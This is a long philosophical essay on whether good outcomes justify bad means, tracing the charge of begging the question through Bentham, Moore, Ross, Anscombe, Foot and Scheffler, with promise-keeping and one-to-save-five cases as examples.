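# Do good outcomes justify bad means? The charge of begging the question, and decisions to build weapons

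## What "the end justifies the means" says, and why each side is accused of assuming its answer

"The end justifies the means" means that a good enough result can make right an act that would otherwise be wrong. People use the saying to defend lying for a good cause, torturing a prisoner for information or bombing a city to shorten a war, and others condemn the same acts by denying it. Moral philosophers are divided over it. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their outcomes, even when they would produce the better outcome. The disagreement matters in practice whenever someone proposes to do something terrible, or to prepare for it, to prevent something worse. Decisions to use, threaten with, design or supply weapons are among the clearest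 examples.

Each side also complains that the other's case assumes what it ought to prove. Judging that complaint takes some care about what the saying claims, because people use it to mean at least three different things.

### Three readings of the saying

Taken literally, the saying would mean that any end justifies any means, which nobody believes. Wanting to get home in time for dinner does not entitle a driver to run over a pedestrian who is in the way. Consequentialists reject the literal reading as firmly as anyone else, because a death is a far worse result than missing dinner.

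A much weaker reading, which nearly everybody accepts, is that some good ends outweigh some bad means. For example, most people who had promised to meet a friend would break the promise if they had to drive an injured stranger to hospital, and would think they were justified.

The disputed claim is that only an act's results can justify it. If that is true, nothing else about the act can count for or against it, and no kind of act is ruled out in advance, including lying, torture and killing an innocent person. Consequentialists accept the claim and deontologists deny it.

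Popular arguments often switch from one reading to another. Someone asks, "You would lie to save a life, wouldn't you?", is told yes, and concludes that the end justifies the means. The example supports the weak reading, which was never in doubt. It leaves open whether there was any reason against the lie besides its effects, and whether the reasons against some other act might be too strong for any effects to outweigh. Critics make the same switch in the opposite direction. *Utilitarianism*, a critique of the theory by the Christian ministry Probe Ministries, argues that if worthwhile ends justified means, Hitler could have justified the Holocaust by the aim of purifying the human race. But a consequentialist can easily condemn the Holocaust, because "purifying" the race was not a good end and the murder of millions is among the worst results in history. The example refutes the view that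 any end can justify the means, which consequentialists do not hold.

### The old ban and Bentham's conditions

The denial has a long religious history. In his letter to the Romans (3:8), Paul complains that slanderers accuse him of teaching "let us do evil, that good may come", and Christian moralists drew from the verse a general ban on doing evil for the sake of good. Critics of the Jesuits later accused the order of teaching the opposite. Their favourite evidence came from the Jesuit Hermann Busenbaum, who wrote in a seventeenth-century handbook of moral theology that where the end is lawful, the means are lawful too. But Busenbaum ruled out force and injustice in the case he was discussing, so he claimed much less than his critics said he did.

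The most useful early analysis comes from a friend of the saying. Jeremy Bentham, in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), gave "The End justifies the Means" a short chapter of its own. Bentham was an English legal reformer and the founder of modern utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that measures outcomes by happiness. His book, which an editor put together from unfinished papers, is a catalogue of the bad arguments that politicians use to block or push through a measure, and it is a little surprising to find the saying there. Bentham did accept it, though only on three conditions, all of which must hold:

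- The end must be good.
- The means must be good in themselves or, if they are bad, must contain less evil than there is good in the end.
- No other way of reaching the same end would have contained more good or less evil.

The fallacy lies in leaving the conditions out, so that a speaker points to a fine purpose and treats every other question as closed.

Suppose a police chief could stop a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. Peace in the streets is a good end, so he meets the first condition. To meet the second, he has to weigh the deaths the riot would cause against the man's punishment and the damage to the courts if the fraud comes out. Most such schemes fail the third condition, because a curfew or an honest appeal might have worked as well. A consequentialist who takes Bentham's conditions seriously will therefore reject many proposals that people defend with the saying.

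A deontologist can agree with Bentham that the chief acts wrongly if he fails any of the three conditions, but she denies that meeting all three is enough to justify him. Their disagreement centers on the second condition, which weighs the evil of the means against the good of the end and is met if the good is greater. Someone who thinks that framing an innocent man wrongs him, however much good it does, has no reason to accept that meeting the conditions is enough.

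Bentham thought that governments, at least, cannot avoid weighing good ends against bad means. In *Principles of Legislation* (quoted on the *Jeremy Bentham* page of This Is Common Sense, a quotation site), he told lawmakers that every law is an evil because it infringes liberty. A legislator should therefore make sure that the things he wants to prevent really are evils, and that they are greater than the evils he uses to prevent them. This is a strong argument for the weak reading of the saying, since anyone who accepts prisons and taxes accepts that some good ends outweigh some bad means. It does not show that only results can justify an act, because a deontologist can support prisons for the guilty and still refuse to imprison an innocent man.

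### One killing to prevent five

Philosophers test the disputed claim on cases simplified to isolate the disagreement. In the simplest, a person can prevent five murders only by killing a sixth person. All six are innocent strangers to her. The sixth is in no danger from anyone else, nobody will ever find out what she did, and her choice will have no effects beyond the deaths.

A consequentialist who looks only at those deaths will tell her to kill, since one killing is a smaller evil than five. Many deontologists will tell her not to, because they believe in constraints. A constraint, also called a "side constraint" or "agent-centred restriction", is a ban on a kind of act that holds even when breaking it once would prevent more breaches of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains the idea, each person must obey such a norm, but nobody has to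 maximise how often people in general obey it.

It matters that the five face murderers. In a better-known case, Transplant, a surgeon can save five patients with failing organs by killing one healthy patient and dividing up his organs. A consequentialist can object that a killing is so much worse than a death from disease that one killing outweighs five such deaths. That reply doesn't help when the five deaths are killings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consequentialists disagree widely about what makes an outcome good. Some count only pleasure or satisfied desires, others care how fairly people share good things, and a few treat every violated right as bad in itself. Even the last group seems committed to killing the sixth person, because five violated rights are worse than one.

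Two more terms help state what the deontologist believes. A reason or value is agent-neutral when it is the same for everyone, and agent-relative when it refers to the person acting. "That there be fewer killings" gives everyone the same aim, while "that I not kill" gives each person a separate one. The woman in the case can fulfil hers only by not killing the sixth person herself, however many killings other people commit. Agent-relative reasons are common in ordinary life. A father, for example, has a duty to feed his own child that a stranger does not share, and this duty is as objective as any other. Consequentialists generally rank outcomes agent-neutrally, so it makes no difference to them whether the woman or somebody else commits a given killing.

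The word "outcome" covers everything that will be the case if someone does the act, but the two sides disagree about whether that includes the act itself.

### Begging the question

To beg the question is to argue from a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has reason to accept. Suppose a woman wonders whether her accountant is honest, and her brother says he must be, because the accountant told him so. The accountant may well be honest, but only someone who already trusts him would take his word for it, so the brother has given her no reason to stop doubting him.

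The charge of begging the question is easy to overuse. In any valid argument the premises guarantee the conclusion, so an opponent can always complain that the premises already contained it. The test is whether someone who doubts the conclusion could have an independent reason to accept the premise. If the brother had gone through the books and found them in order, his argument would reach the same conclusion without begging the question. Even when the charge is correct, it doesn't show that the conclusion is false, only that the argument gives doubters no reason to accept it.

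Bentham thought most of the fallacies on Aristotle's list too feeble to deceive anybody, but he allowed that begging the question might be one of two exceptions. His own catalogue of fallacies has a chapter on "question-begging appellatives", names that already imply a judgment. "Murder" is one, because it means a wrongful killing, whereas "killing" is about as neutral a word as English offers. Anyone who calls the killing of the sixth person a murder has assumed it was wrong before arguing the point. Describing it as "saving five people" names the act after its end and favors the opposite conclusion.

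### The charge, in three forms

Each side accuses the other of begging the question, that is, of assuming the disputed theory in its argument about ends and means.

Deontologists bring this charge against the argument that good results justify the act. Someone says that killing the sixth person is right because four more people will be alive afterwards. The deontologist accepts the arithmetic and may accept that four lives are a weighty reason. But to conclude that the killing is right, the speaker also needs the premise that the act with the best outcome is right whatever else is true of it, and this premise is consequentialism. Bentham's principle of utility makes the same assumption. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he defined it as the principle that approves or disapproves "of every action whatsoever" by its tendency to increase or diminish happiness.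 Deontologists agree that happiness counts, but they deny that it decides the case for every action.

Bentham saw this difficulty and held that nobody can prove the principle directly, because a chain of proofs has to start somewhere. He added that people who attack the principle unknowingly draw their reasons from it. His point about proof is fair, but a deontologist can say the same about her own starting point. His point about critics applies to some of them, such as the moralist who warns that lying will destroy public trust, but not to someone who objects that she has no right to sacrifice the sixth person's life. G. E. Moore, in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), tried to settle the question by claiming that "right" can only mean "productive of good results".

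Consequentialists bring the charge against people who reply "but the means are bad". They ask what makes the means bad. If the answer is the victim's death and his family's grief, the consequentialist has already counted those harms in weighing one death against five. If the answer is that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the results, the objector has repeated her conclusion. Probe Ministries gives a clear example in its critique, which says that we all know the end does not justify the means, and that means must meet "some objective and consistent standard of morality". Bentham would have said that his own theory provided such a standard. The critique assumes that the standard must be something other than results, which is the point in dispute.

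Deontologists can argue better by starting from a particular case. Many people who hold no moral theory, and some consequentialists, find it obvious that the surgeon in Transplant must not cut up his healthy patient. A person can believe this while still doubting deontology, so an argument that starts from it does not beg the question just because consequentialists reject its conclusion. Consequentialists can reply that the conviction is unreliable because it comes from squeamishness or from habits that work well in normal hospitals, but that reply disputes the evidence and does not show that the argument is circular.

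The remaining form of the charge concerns the phrase "better outcome," which both sides use. They commonly say that killing the sixth person would have the better outcome, then argue about whether this settles what the woman should do. Though the description sounds neutral, it requires ranking the outcomes from no particular person's point of view, by adding up the deaths and ignoring who kills whom. Consequentialists think about value in just that way. Deontologists who accept the ranking are in the awkward position of telling people to take a course they admit is worse. The usual definition of deontology already contains the phrase, so they may have accepted it before the argument began. Philippa Foot, a twentieth-century English philosopher, denied that they have to accept it.

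A deontologist can also build the opposite answer into the ranking. She might insist that no outcome containing the deliberate killing of an innocent person could be the better one, but then she is already judging the act when she ranks the outcomes. She would also have to explain how the other outcome could be better, since it contains five such killings.

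## Whether "right" just means "having the best results"

Bentham thought nobody could prove his principle directly. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore agreed with him that results decide what is right, but thought friendship and the enjoyment of beauty far more valuable than mere pleasure. Moore claimed that "right" can mean nothing but "cause of a good result", and he hoped this would settle what Bentham had left unproved. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* he also defined a duty as the act that will bring more good into the universe than any alternative, and he called this "demonstrably certain".

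If Moore was correct, the end always justifies the means. Anyone who called an act wrong while admitting that it would have the best results would be contradicting herself, like someone who calls a man a married bachelor.

### The argument from the value of a duty

Moore supported the definition with a short proof. When we call an act somebody's duty, he says, we mean that doing it would be unique in value. The act can't be the only valuable thing in the world, because there are many duties, and each would then be the only valuable thing. It can't be the best thing in the world for the same reason. Moore concludes that the act must be unique in that the whole world will be better if the person does it than if she does anything else open to her. Its effects therefore matter as much as any value it has in itself.

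Suppose that the woman who can prevent five murders only by killing a sixth person refuses to kill, and that her refusal has great value in itself. Moore would count that value along with the value of everything that follows from the refusal, including the five murders. If the total is lower than it would have been had she killed, it would have been better if she had not refused. Moore says that this is "obviously equivalent" to saying that she ought not to have refused. He treats the motto "let justice be done, though the heavens fall" in the same way. In his view, anyone who accepts it must believe that the universe gains more from the justice than it loses when the heavens fall.

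Moore assumes his conclusion at both the start and the end of his proof. Deontologists agree that a duty is unique in being the only thing the person may do in the circumstances, but they have no reason to agree that it is unique in *value* unless they already think that duties depend on value. At the end, Moore treats "it would have been better if she had not refused", a judgment about the world, as obviously equivalent to "she ought not to have refused", a judgment about the woman's conduct. Many deontologists accept the first and deny the second, so he has to prove that the two are equivalent.

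Moore's argument also has a gap, because he considers whether a duty might be the best thing in the world, but not whether it might be the best in itself of the acts open to the person at the time. This second view is consistent, since different acts could be the best available on different occasions. It would also suit someone who thinks duty depends on the kind of act rather than on its effects.

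### The open-question test

Moore had already given his critics a way to attack the definition. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of the same book, he argued that nobody can define "good". If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be asking whether pleasure is pleasant, which is hardly a question at all. But people do wonder whether pleasure is good, and they understand each other when they argue about it, so the two words must stand for different ideas. Moore thought any other definition of "good" would fail the same test. Philosophers now call this the open-question argument.

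G. E. Moore wanted to stop people from settling moral arguments by defining words. He wrote that nobody can "foist upon us" the axiom that pleasure is the only good by pretending that this is what "good" means. He suspected Bentham of doing something similar with "right". He also complained that writers who start from a definition tend to cut opponents short by replying, "This is not an open question".

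The test works just as well on Moore's own definition. A person can be sure that killing the sixth stranger would have the best results and still ask whether it would be right. Even a consequentialist, who thinks the answer is yes, can see that this is a real question.

In *The Meaning of Good*, a review of Moore's book, Bertrand Russell (1904) made this objection almost at once. He imagined proving to a man that a certain act would have the best results. The man might still ask why he should do it, and the answer would have to be, "Because you ought to do what will have the best results." That tells him something new. If Moore's definition were correct, the answer would only repeat what he had already accepted.

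Moore had a partial defence. He had announced in his opening chapter that he would use "right" only for what is good as a means, and a writer may define a word as he pleases. But "the end always justifies the means" is then true only as Moore uses the words. The moralists who deny the saying use "right" in its ordinary sense, so his definition can't show that they are mistaken.

Some philosophers reply that the test begs the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that anyone who defines "good" as "pleasant" thinks that "pleasure is good" *is* true by definition, and the test assumes that it isn't. A correct definition may also be far from obvious to people who use the word every day. Other critics point out that water is H2O even though "water" and "H2O" express different ideas, so goodness might turn out to be some natural property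 in the same way. These objections to the test are serious, but they give little support to Moore's argument about ends and means. Anyone who thinks "right" has a hidden meaning has to show what it is. If being right is the same thing as having the best results in the way that water is H2O, that would be a discovery that needs evidence.

Russell's objection persuaded Moore. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore's later book *Ethics* (1912) treated "ought" as distinct from "good". He accepted that a person can say without contradiction that some acts are wrong even though they would do the most good. He still believed that the right act is always the one that most promotes the good, but he now called this self-evident and did not argue for it at length. He seems to have considered only absolutist opponents like Immanuel Kant, who held that lying and killing are wrong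 whatever the consequences. Moore's principle is easier to accept as self-evident if the only alternative is never to lie, even to save a life.

Moore gave up the definition, but he did not have to give up consequentialism. Russell was not a deontologist either. The closest thing to a self-evident rule he could suggest was that we ought to do what, as far as we can judge, will have the best consequences, and he doubted whether even that was quite true.

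### Ross and the broken promise

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross thought it implausible that "right" means "productive of the best results". He moved the argument from what the word means to what *makes* right acts right. Arsenic can make a drink dangerous although "dangerous" does not mean "containing arsenic". In the same way, good results might be what makes every right act right, whatever the word means.

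Ross thought that several different things can make an act right. He called them prima facie duties, meaning features that would make an act a duty if nothing else of moral importance were involved. He apologised for the phrase, because a prima facie duty is not quite a duty. His list included keeping a promise, repairing a wrong one has done, repaying a kindness, giving people what they deserve, doing good to others and improving one's own character. It also included not injuring people, which he thought more binding than helping them. When these considerations conflict, a person has to study the situation and judge which is the most pressing. Ross had no formula for this and thought that the judgment is never certain.

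Ross accepted that good ends sometimes outweigh bad means. He and Moore would agree that someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing. Moore would say this is because the drive does more good, while Ross would say it is because relieving the stranger's distress is the more pressing duty. Ross would add that the promise still counts, which is why the driver feels some compunction and owes his friend something afterwards.

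To separate the two explanations, Ross made the results almost equal. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A. Breaking it would let the promiser produce 1,001 units for B, to whom he has promised nothing, with all other effects equally good. On Moore's principle, he must break the promise for the one extra unit. Ross thought that hardly anyone would find this self-evident on reflection, and that most people would want a much larger gain before they broke their word. He thought the same would be true if the extra unit went to A himself, through some benefit other than the promised one.

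Consequentialists usually reply that the other effects are never equal, because each broken promise weakens the trust on which people depend. Ross answered with algebra, which can be illustrated with numbers. If keeping the promise strengthens trust by 30 units and breaking it damages trust by 20, keeping it is worth 1,030 units and breaking it 981, so the consequentialist can tell the man to keep his word. But if the benefit to B rises from 1,001 units to 1,051, breaking the promise is worth 1,031, and the consequentialist must again recommend breaking it for the sake of a single unit. However much trust is worth, Ross can always choose a benefit to B just large enough to outweigh it. He also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Nobody else's trust is at stake, but Ross thought the promise would still bind.

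Like the verdict on Transplant, the example does not beg the question. It also needs to show fairly little, because Moore had claimed that his principle was self-evident, and it counts against that claim if thoughtful people consider the principle carefully and still doubt it.

A consequentialist can still attribute the doubt to habit, as she can with Transplant. Nobody in real life can tell 1,000 units of good from 1,001, and a man who broke his word whenever he thought he saw a tiny gain would often be wrong. But if she gives this reply, she needs evidence for it, and she can no longer claim that the principle is obvious.

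### "What else could justify the means?"

People who have never read Moore often reach his conclusion through a rhetorical question. On the website AskPhilosophers, a reader asked whether a police officer may lie in court to convict a defendant he knows to be guilty. The philosopher Gentzler (2005) began her reply, "What else could justify the means other than the end?" She granted that keeping a violent criminal off the streets might seem to outweigh one lie, but said that we must also consider the ends of the whole justice system, which include protecting innocent people from conviction. Courts are more likely to find out who did what if every witness tells the truth than if each decides when a lie is worth telling.

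Her advice about perjury is sensible, and a deontologist could accept it. But the opening question works as an argument only if it has no answer, and Ross has several. If someone asks a woman why she is giving a man fifty pounds, she can say that she borrowed it from him last month. The debt justifies the payment even if a charity would make better use of the money. In the perjury case, the officer has sworn to tell the truth, and the oath is a reason not to lie whether or not the lie would do harm.

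The question is persuasive partly because of the word "means". A means is something a person does for the sake of an end, so the end explains why she does it. In Transplant, the other patients' need explains why the surgeon would think of cutting up his healthy patient, but it doesn't follow that their need makes the killing permissible. A consequentialist may insist that debts and oaths matter only because of their effects. She may be right, but she would have to argue for it, and anyone who asks the rhetorical question takes it for granted.

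### Ross and Anscombe on what needs no proof

Consequentialists can fairly make the same complaint about Ross. He says it is "as self-evident as anything could be" that a promise gives someone a moral claim on us. He admits that he can't prove this to readers who don't find it self-evident, and can only ask them to think again. Moore could have said the same about the principle in *Ethics*.

Ross does have some advantages over Moore. He claims only that promises count for something, while Moore has to claim that nothing but results ever counts. Ross also notes that consequentialists like Moore drew up their list of good things by the same method he used, reflecting on what they really thought. Moore could not prove that knowledge or beauty was worth having, or that one good was greater than another, so he was badly placed to object when Ross relied on reflection about promises.

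The argument is much weaker against Bentham. Ross says that the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics, as observations are the data of science, and that a theory has to fit them. Bentham wanted to reform those convictions, so he would hardly have accepted them as the standard for judging his reforms. Ross let people discard a conviction only if it conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection. But he also allowed that some of our strongest moral repulsions might be relics of forgotten taboos, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* points out, so he owes Bentham some account of which convictions to trust.

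Elizabeth Anscombe, an Oxford philosopher and a Catholic, rejected the terms of the debate in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). In her view, the phrase "morally right" made sense when people believed in a divine lawgiver. Philosophers who had dropped the belief kept using the phrase, as if people still called acts "criminal" after abolishing and forgetting the criminal courts. If she was correct, Moore and Ross were arguing over a word that no longer had a clear meaning. Her essay also gave consequentialism its name, which she applied more widely than most writers do today. She included even Ross, because he thought a great enough national interest could outweigh the wrong of condemning an innocent man.

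She proposed that we ask instead whether an act is *unjust*. Punishing a man for something the court knows he did not do is unjust, whatever the consequences. Anyone who disputed this, she wrote, "would only be pretending not to know what 'unjust' means".

This looks like Moore's argument with a different word, but Anscombe handled it more carefully. A consequentialist can agree that a police chief who frames an innocent man to stop a riot treats him unjustly, and then ask whether the chief should do it anyway. Anscombe accepted that this question makes sense. She leaned towards an answer she found in Plato and Aristotle, that human beings need to be just in order to live well. She admitted that this answer had a "huge gap", because nobody could yet explain what living well consists of.

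The remark in the essay most often accused of begging the question is about anyone who really thinks in advance that having an innocent man executed might be an option. Anscombe wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." Brad Hooker, himself a consequentialist, called this a textbook case of begging the question. *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises* (2004), an essay defending her, replies that she was declining to argue, so she can't have been arguing badly. That is correct, but a refusal to argue gives no reason to anyone who is in doubt, and calling the doubter corrupt presupposes that the matter is closed.

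When Anscombe read the paper aloud, someone in the audience raised the hard case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen-bomb war. She answered that there was little hope of averting a war by giving in to people who would make such a demand, and that the government might have other choices, such as pretending to agree and then arranging for the man to escape. These are good points, but they concern what would happen, so a consequentialist could make them too.

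A better argument may lie behind the refusal. Frey (2020) reads Anscombe as holding that any sound account of practical reasoning must include absolute prohibitions. A doubter could examine that argument, but he would need to see the account, and Anscombe said that the philosophy of her time was not equipped to provide it.

### Arguing from shared verdicts

Some philosophers have looked outside ethics for premises that don't beg the question. Samuel Scheffler, for example, appealed to what counts as rational in ordinary life. Others have started from moral judgments that both sides already share, as the consequentialist W. A. Pickard-Cambridge did when he argued with Ross in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their exchange.

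In one of Pickard-Cambridge's cases, a man promises to replace a violinist's string by four o'clock the next day, but the violinist dies at three. Everyone agrees that the man need not replace the string. Pickard-Cambridge could easily explain this by saying that replacing it would now do nobody any good. In another case, a rich miser pretends to be poor and gets a promise of money from someone who pities him. Nearly everyone agrees that the promise doesn't bind once the fraud comes out.

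Ross answered that we must interpret promises with common sense. Both men took it for granted that the promise would lapse if the violinist died, and the miser broke an unspoken agreement to tell the truth. Pickard-Cambridge's side could then suggest that people understand promises this way because keeping them in such cases would do no good.

Ross replied with a case of his own. A dying man hands his property to a friend, who promises to pass it on to a third person. The third person knows nothing about it, and nobody will ever find out what the friend does. If a fourth person could make better use of the property, Pickard-Cambridge's principle would require the friend to give it to him instead. Ross called that outrageous. A consequentialist might reply that ordinary opinion about this case is less settled than Ross supposed, particularly if the fourth person is poor and the third is rich.

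Neither Ross nor Pickard-Cambridge won the argument, but each gave the other a reason that did not depend on accepting his theory first. Ross pointed out that good results might always accompany right acts without being what makes them right. So even if Pickard-Cambridge had matched every common verdict about promises, he, like any consequentialist, would still have had to show that the results explain those verdicts better than the promise does.

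## Whether the result of a wrong act can be called better

Ross imagined a man breaking a promise to produce one extra unit of good. He accepted that the results would be slightly better, but denied that breaking the promise would be right. Many deontologists similarly say that the woman who refuses to kill one stranger to save five acts rightly, even though the outcome is worse. Philippa Foot thought they should not have agreed that the outcome is worse, because a consequentialist then needs very little more to argue that the woman acted wrongly.

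Foot (1920–2010) taught at Oxford and later in California. She invented the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. She made her case about outcomes in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues", which she gave as a lecture to American philosophers in 1983 and expanded for publication in 1985. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler replied to both versions in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*.

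### Foot's answer

Foot admitted that utilitarianism seems to "haunt" people who refuse to believe in it, herself included. She blamed a "rather simple thought", that nobody could be right to choose a worse state of affairs over a better one. Deontologists who agree that the killing would produce the better state of affairs have to deny this, which sounds absurd. Most deontologists try to explain why it isn't, but Foot advised them to stop agreeing that the killing would produce the better state of affairs.

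Foot accepted that people sometimes need to compare outcomes. Benevolence is the virtue that aims at the good of others, so a benevolent person often has to ask which outcome is better. If rescuers can save either a small group or a large one, they should, out of benevolence, save the large group, and they can sensibly call that the better result. But justice is also a virtue, and its rules about rights, truth-telling and fair shares limit what a person may do out of benevolence. Foot held that the phrase "better state of affairs" gets its moral meaning from benevolence, so it has no moral meaning where justice forbids the act. In her view, nobody can then ask whether a killing and its results, taken together, would be better than a refusal to kill and its results.

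Chess offers a rough parallel. A player looking for the best move compares the legal ones. Stealing his opponent's queen doesn't count as a better move, because it isn't a move at all.

According to Foot, a consequentialist who tells the woman that killing would lead to the better state of affairs is therefore talking nonsense if he is using the words as other people do. If he has given them a special meaning taken from his own theory, he is begging the question, because she has no reason to care about "better" in that sense unless she already accepts the theory.

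Foot softened her claim a little between 1983 and 1985. In 1983 she wrote that "good state of affairs" "has no meaning" when people apply it to a forbidden act together with its consequences. She cut that passage from the 1985 version, where she wrote that the phrase "may mean nothing", and that even if a consequentialist theory gave it a sense, it might "lack a reference". It would then be like "the largest whole number", which has a clear sense but refers to nothing. As Scheffler reads her, she still thought that the comparison had no clear sense for anyone who wasn't already a consequentialist.

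Foot assumes that justice forbids the killing, which a consequentialist may deny. This would beg the question if she were trying to prove that constraints exist, but she wanted only to show that someone who already believes in them can hold that belief without paradox. She was therefore entitled to start from what such a person believes, though her argument gives a doubter no reason to believe in constraints.

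### Good for whom?

Other philosophers have doubted whether a state of affairs can be good at all, however it was produced. In "Good and Evil" (1956), the logician Peter Geach argued that "good", like "small", depends on the noun it describes. A small elephant is small only for an elephant, and a good knife is good only as a knife, whereas someone can see that a car is red without knowing that it is a car. We know what makes a knife good because we know what knives are for, but Geach thought that a word like "event" supplies no such standard. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Goodness and Advice* (2001), argued that everything good is good in some particular way, such as good for somebody or good at something. On her view, a hard frost may be good for skaters and bad for fruit growers, and there is no further question of whether it is simply good.

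If Geach and Thomson are right, Moore's principle fails, because the good he wanted people to produce was not good for anybody in particular. Bentham's view is much less vulnerable, because happiness is good for the people who have it. A utilitarian could give up the word "better" and tell the woman to do whatever produces the most happiness in total. He would still have to show that she ought to do this, but he already had to show that when he used the word "better".

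Foot shared Thomson's suspicion but did not go as far, since she let the rescuers call one result better without saying for whom. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she said she "couldn't get [her] feet on the ground" with ideas like "the best state of affairs".

### Do ordinary people make the comparison?

Scheffler doubted that people stop understanding "better" as soon as an act is unjust. Many moral dilemmas set one person's rights against the welfare of many others. In such cases, even people who aren't consequentialists naturally say that violating the rights would have better results on the whole. Foot couldn't object that benefits to different people can't be added up, because she was happy to talk about "maximum welfare".

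He is right about how people talk, so Foot is wrong to claim that the words have no meaning. Even in chess, people understand the remark that the cheat now has a better position.

It is less clear how much this helps the consequentialist. When people say that a lie would have had better results, they usually mean what would happen afterwards, such as who would be saved or hurt, and not the lie itself. But Foot was talking about the act and its results together, and consequentialists normally rank the two together as well, as Scheffler explained in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). A deontologist can therefore agree that fewer people will die if the woman kills, and even call this a better result, without agreeing that the killing and the four extra survivors, taken together, are better. Some consequentialists would also refuse to call the combination better, because they count the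 killing as a very bad part of the outcome. Muñoz, in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, thinks their theory loses much of its appeal when they do this.

There may be a way to reach Foot's conclusion without her claims about meaning. She wrote that a benevolent person does not wish for anyone, himself included, to commit a killing that would minimise killings. The philosopher Kieran Setiya has since defended a similar idea, which *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) finds convincing. Suppose that a stranger in another town faces the woman's choice. According to Setiya, we should hope that the stranger doesn't kill either. If everybody should hope for this, whoever is making the choice, then the preference is agent-neutral, and a deontologist can deny that the killing would lead to the better outcome while using "better outcome" in its ordinary sense. Setiya also used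 the idea to build constraints into an agent-neutral form of consequentialism. Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, reply that his version fails to capture some features of constraints.

### Counting violations

Scheffler's most damaging reply does not rely on the idea of a "better state of affairs". In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* he described a case like the woman's, in which one person can stop five others from breaking a moral rule only by breaking it herself and harming an innocent stranger. He did not specify the rule, so that each deontologist could supply one she believes in. He kept the numbers low because some deontologists allow people to break a rule to prevent a catastrophe.

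He asked how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act when doing it would minimize the number of such acts. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who believed in constraints, had asked the same question about a constraint he called C: "If nonviolation of C is so important, shouldn't that be the goal?"

Counting violations doesn't require a theory of value. The puzzle does need the premise that violations are objectionable, but by this Scheffler means only that having none would be morally preferable to having some. Strictly, this doesn't imply that one violation is preferable to five, since a person might care only whether there are any. But hardly anyone thinks of murder that way. Foot didn't, since she wrote that "in the abstract" a benevolent person must wish for as little loss and harm as possible.

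She might have rejected even the modest premise, but Scheffler thought that would leave too much unexplained. Deontologists tell people not to kill even when they would profit from it. This makes sense if morality involves judging the killing from a wider point of view than the killer's own, and the killing is bad from that point of view. If it didn't matter from that point of view whether people killed each other, it would be hard to explain why someone who stood to gain should hold back. An egoist, who thinks that each person should pursue his own advantage, doesn't have this problem. He never said it would be good if people in general got what they wanted, so nobody finds it paradoxical when he gets in their way.

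A philosopher who bases morality on the virtues could argue, like the egoist, that injustice is wrong because unjust people live badly. Scheffler replied that this can't be all that is wrong with it. Murder is not wrong mainly because it damages the murderer's own life. Foot could not consistently argue this way in any case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), by 1978 she had given up her early view that the virtues always benefit the person who has them and accepted that justice sometimes benefits only others.

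### Why the thought haunts people

Scheffler also complained that Foot had not explained why the consequentialist's question troubles people who have rejected consequentialism, if the question is either nonsense or jargon.

Foot could fairly reply that people do puzzle over questions that turn out to make no sense, such as what lies north of the North Pole. She could say that they learn to talk about "better states of affairs" from cases like the rescue, and then use the phrase in cases where it doesn't apply.

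Hurley (2017), in *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not*, gives a different explanation. The claim that a person may always do what's best sounds undeniable, but it can mean two things. One is that she may always do the best *act* open to her, the one she has the strongest reasons to do. The other is that she may always bring about the best *outcome*. Hurley thinks only the first is obvious, and deontologists can accept it, because they believe the woman has the strongest reasons not to kill. People who confuse the two will feel that consequentialism must be true even while they reject it.

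This is a good reason not to be impressed by the slogan. But Hurley goes too far in also concluding that critics of consequentialism have no air of paradox to dispel. Scheffler's puzzle about the six people doesn't rely on a claim about what is best, so it remains after Hurley separates the two meanings.

Hurley later expanded his argument into a book. In a review of it, *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, the consequentialist Cummiskey (2026) accepted that some influential arguments for consequentialism beg the question, but pointed out that others don't depend on the slogan. Shelly Kagan, for example, spent most of a long book examining the reasons people have given for constraints and finding them inadequate.

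Cummiskey then accused Hurley, in turn, of begging the question. The philosopher Philip Pettit had argued that consequentialists should encourage people to be honest, respectful and loyal to their friends, and to act for the sake of those things. Hurley granted that Pettit's reasons were good, but said they were the wrong kind because they ultimately depend on outcomes. As Cummiskey says, this objection only describes what someone who already rejects consequentialism will think is wrong with it, and gives a consequentialist no reason to agree.

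### Maximizing rationality

Scheffler agreed with Foot that something supports consequentialism and makes constraints look strange. He thought it was a way of reasoning, which he called maximizing rationality. If someone accepts that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose that option. A nurse who wants to prevent infections and can afford only one of two vaccines will buy the one that prevents more. An egoist reasons the same way about his own advantage.

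Consequentialists apply maximizing rationality to the good of everyone. Scheffler said that someone can use it against constraints without begging the question, because people rely on it all the time for other purposes. He was right, since deontologists themselves accept maximizing rationality whenever they buy vaccines.

It doesn't follow that the woman ought to kill. The principle applies when other things are equal, and she can say that they aren't, since only one of her options requires her to kill somebody. Scheffler considered this answer and allowed that she may have two goals, to reduce the number of killings and to avoid killing anyone herself. He also allowed that it can be rational to sacrifice one goal for another. But he was puzzled that the second goal seems to depend on the first. People tell her not to kill because killings are objectionable, so it is strange if doing as they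 say leads to more killings.

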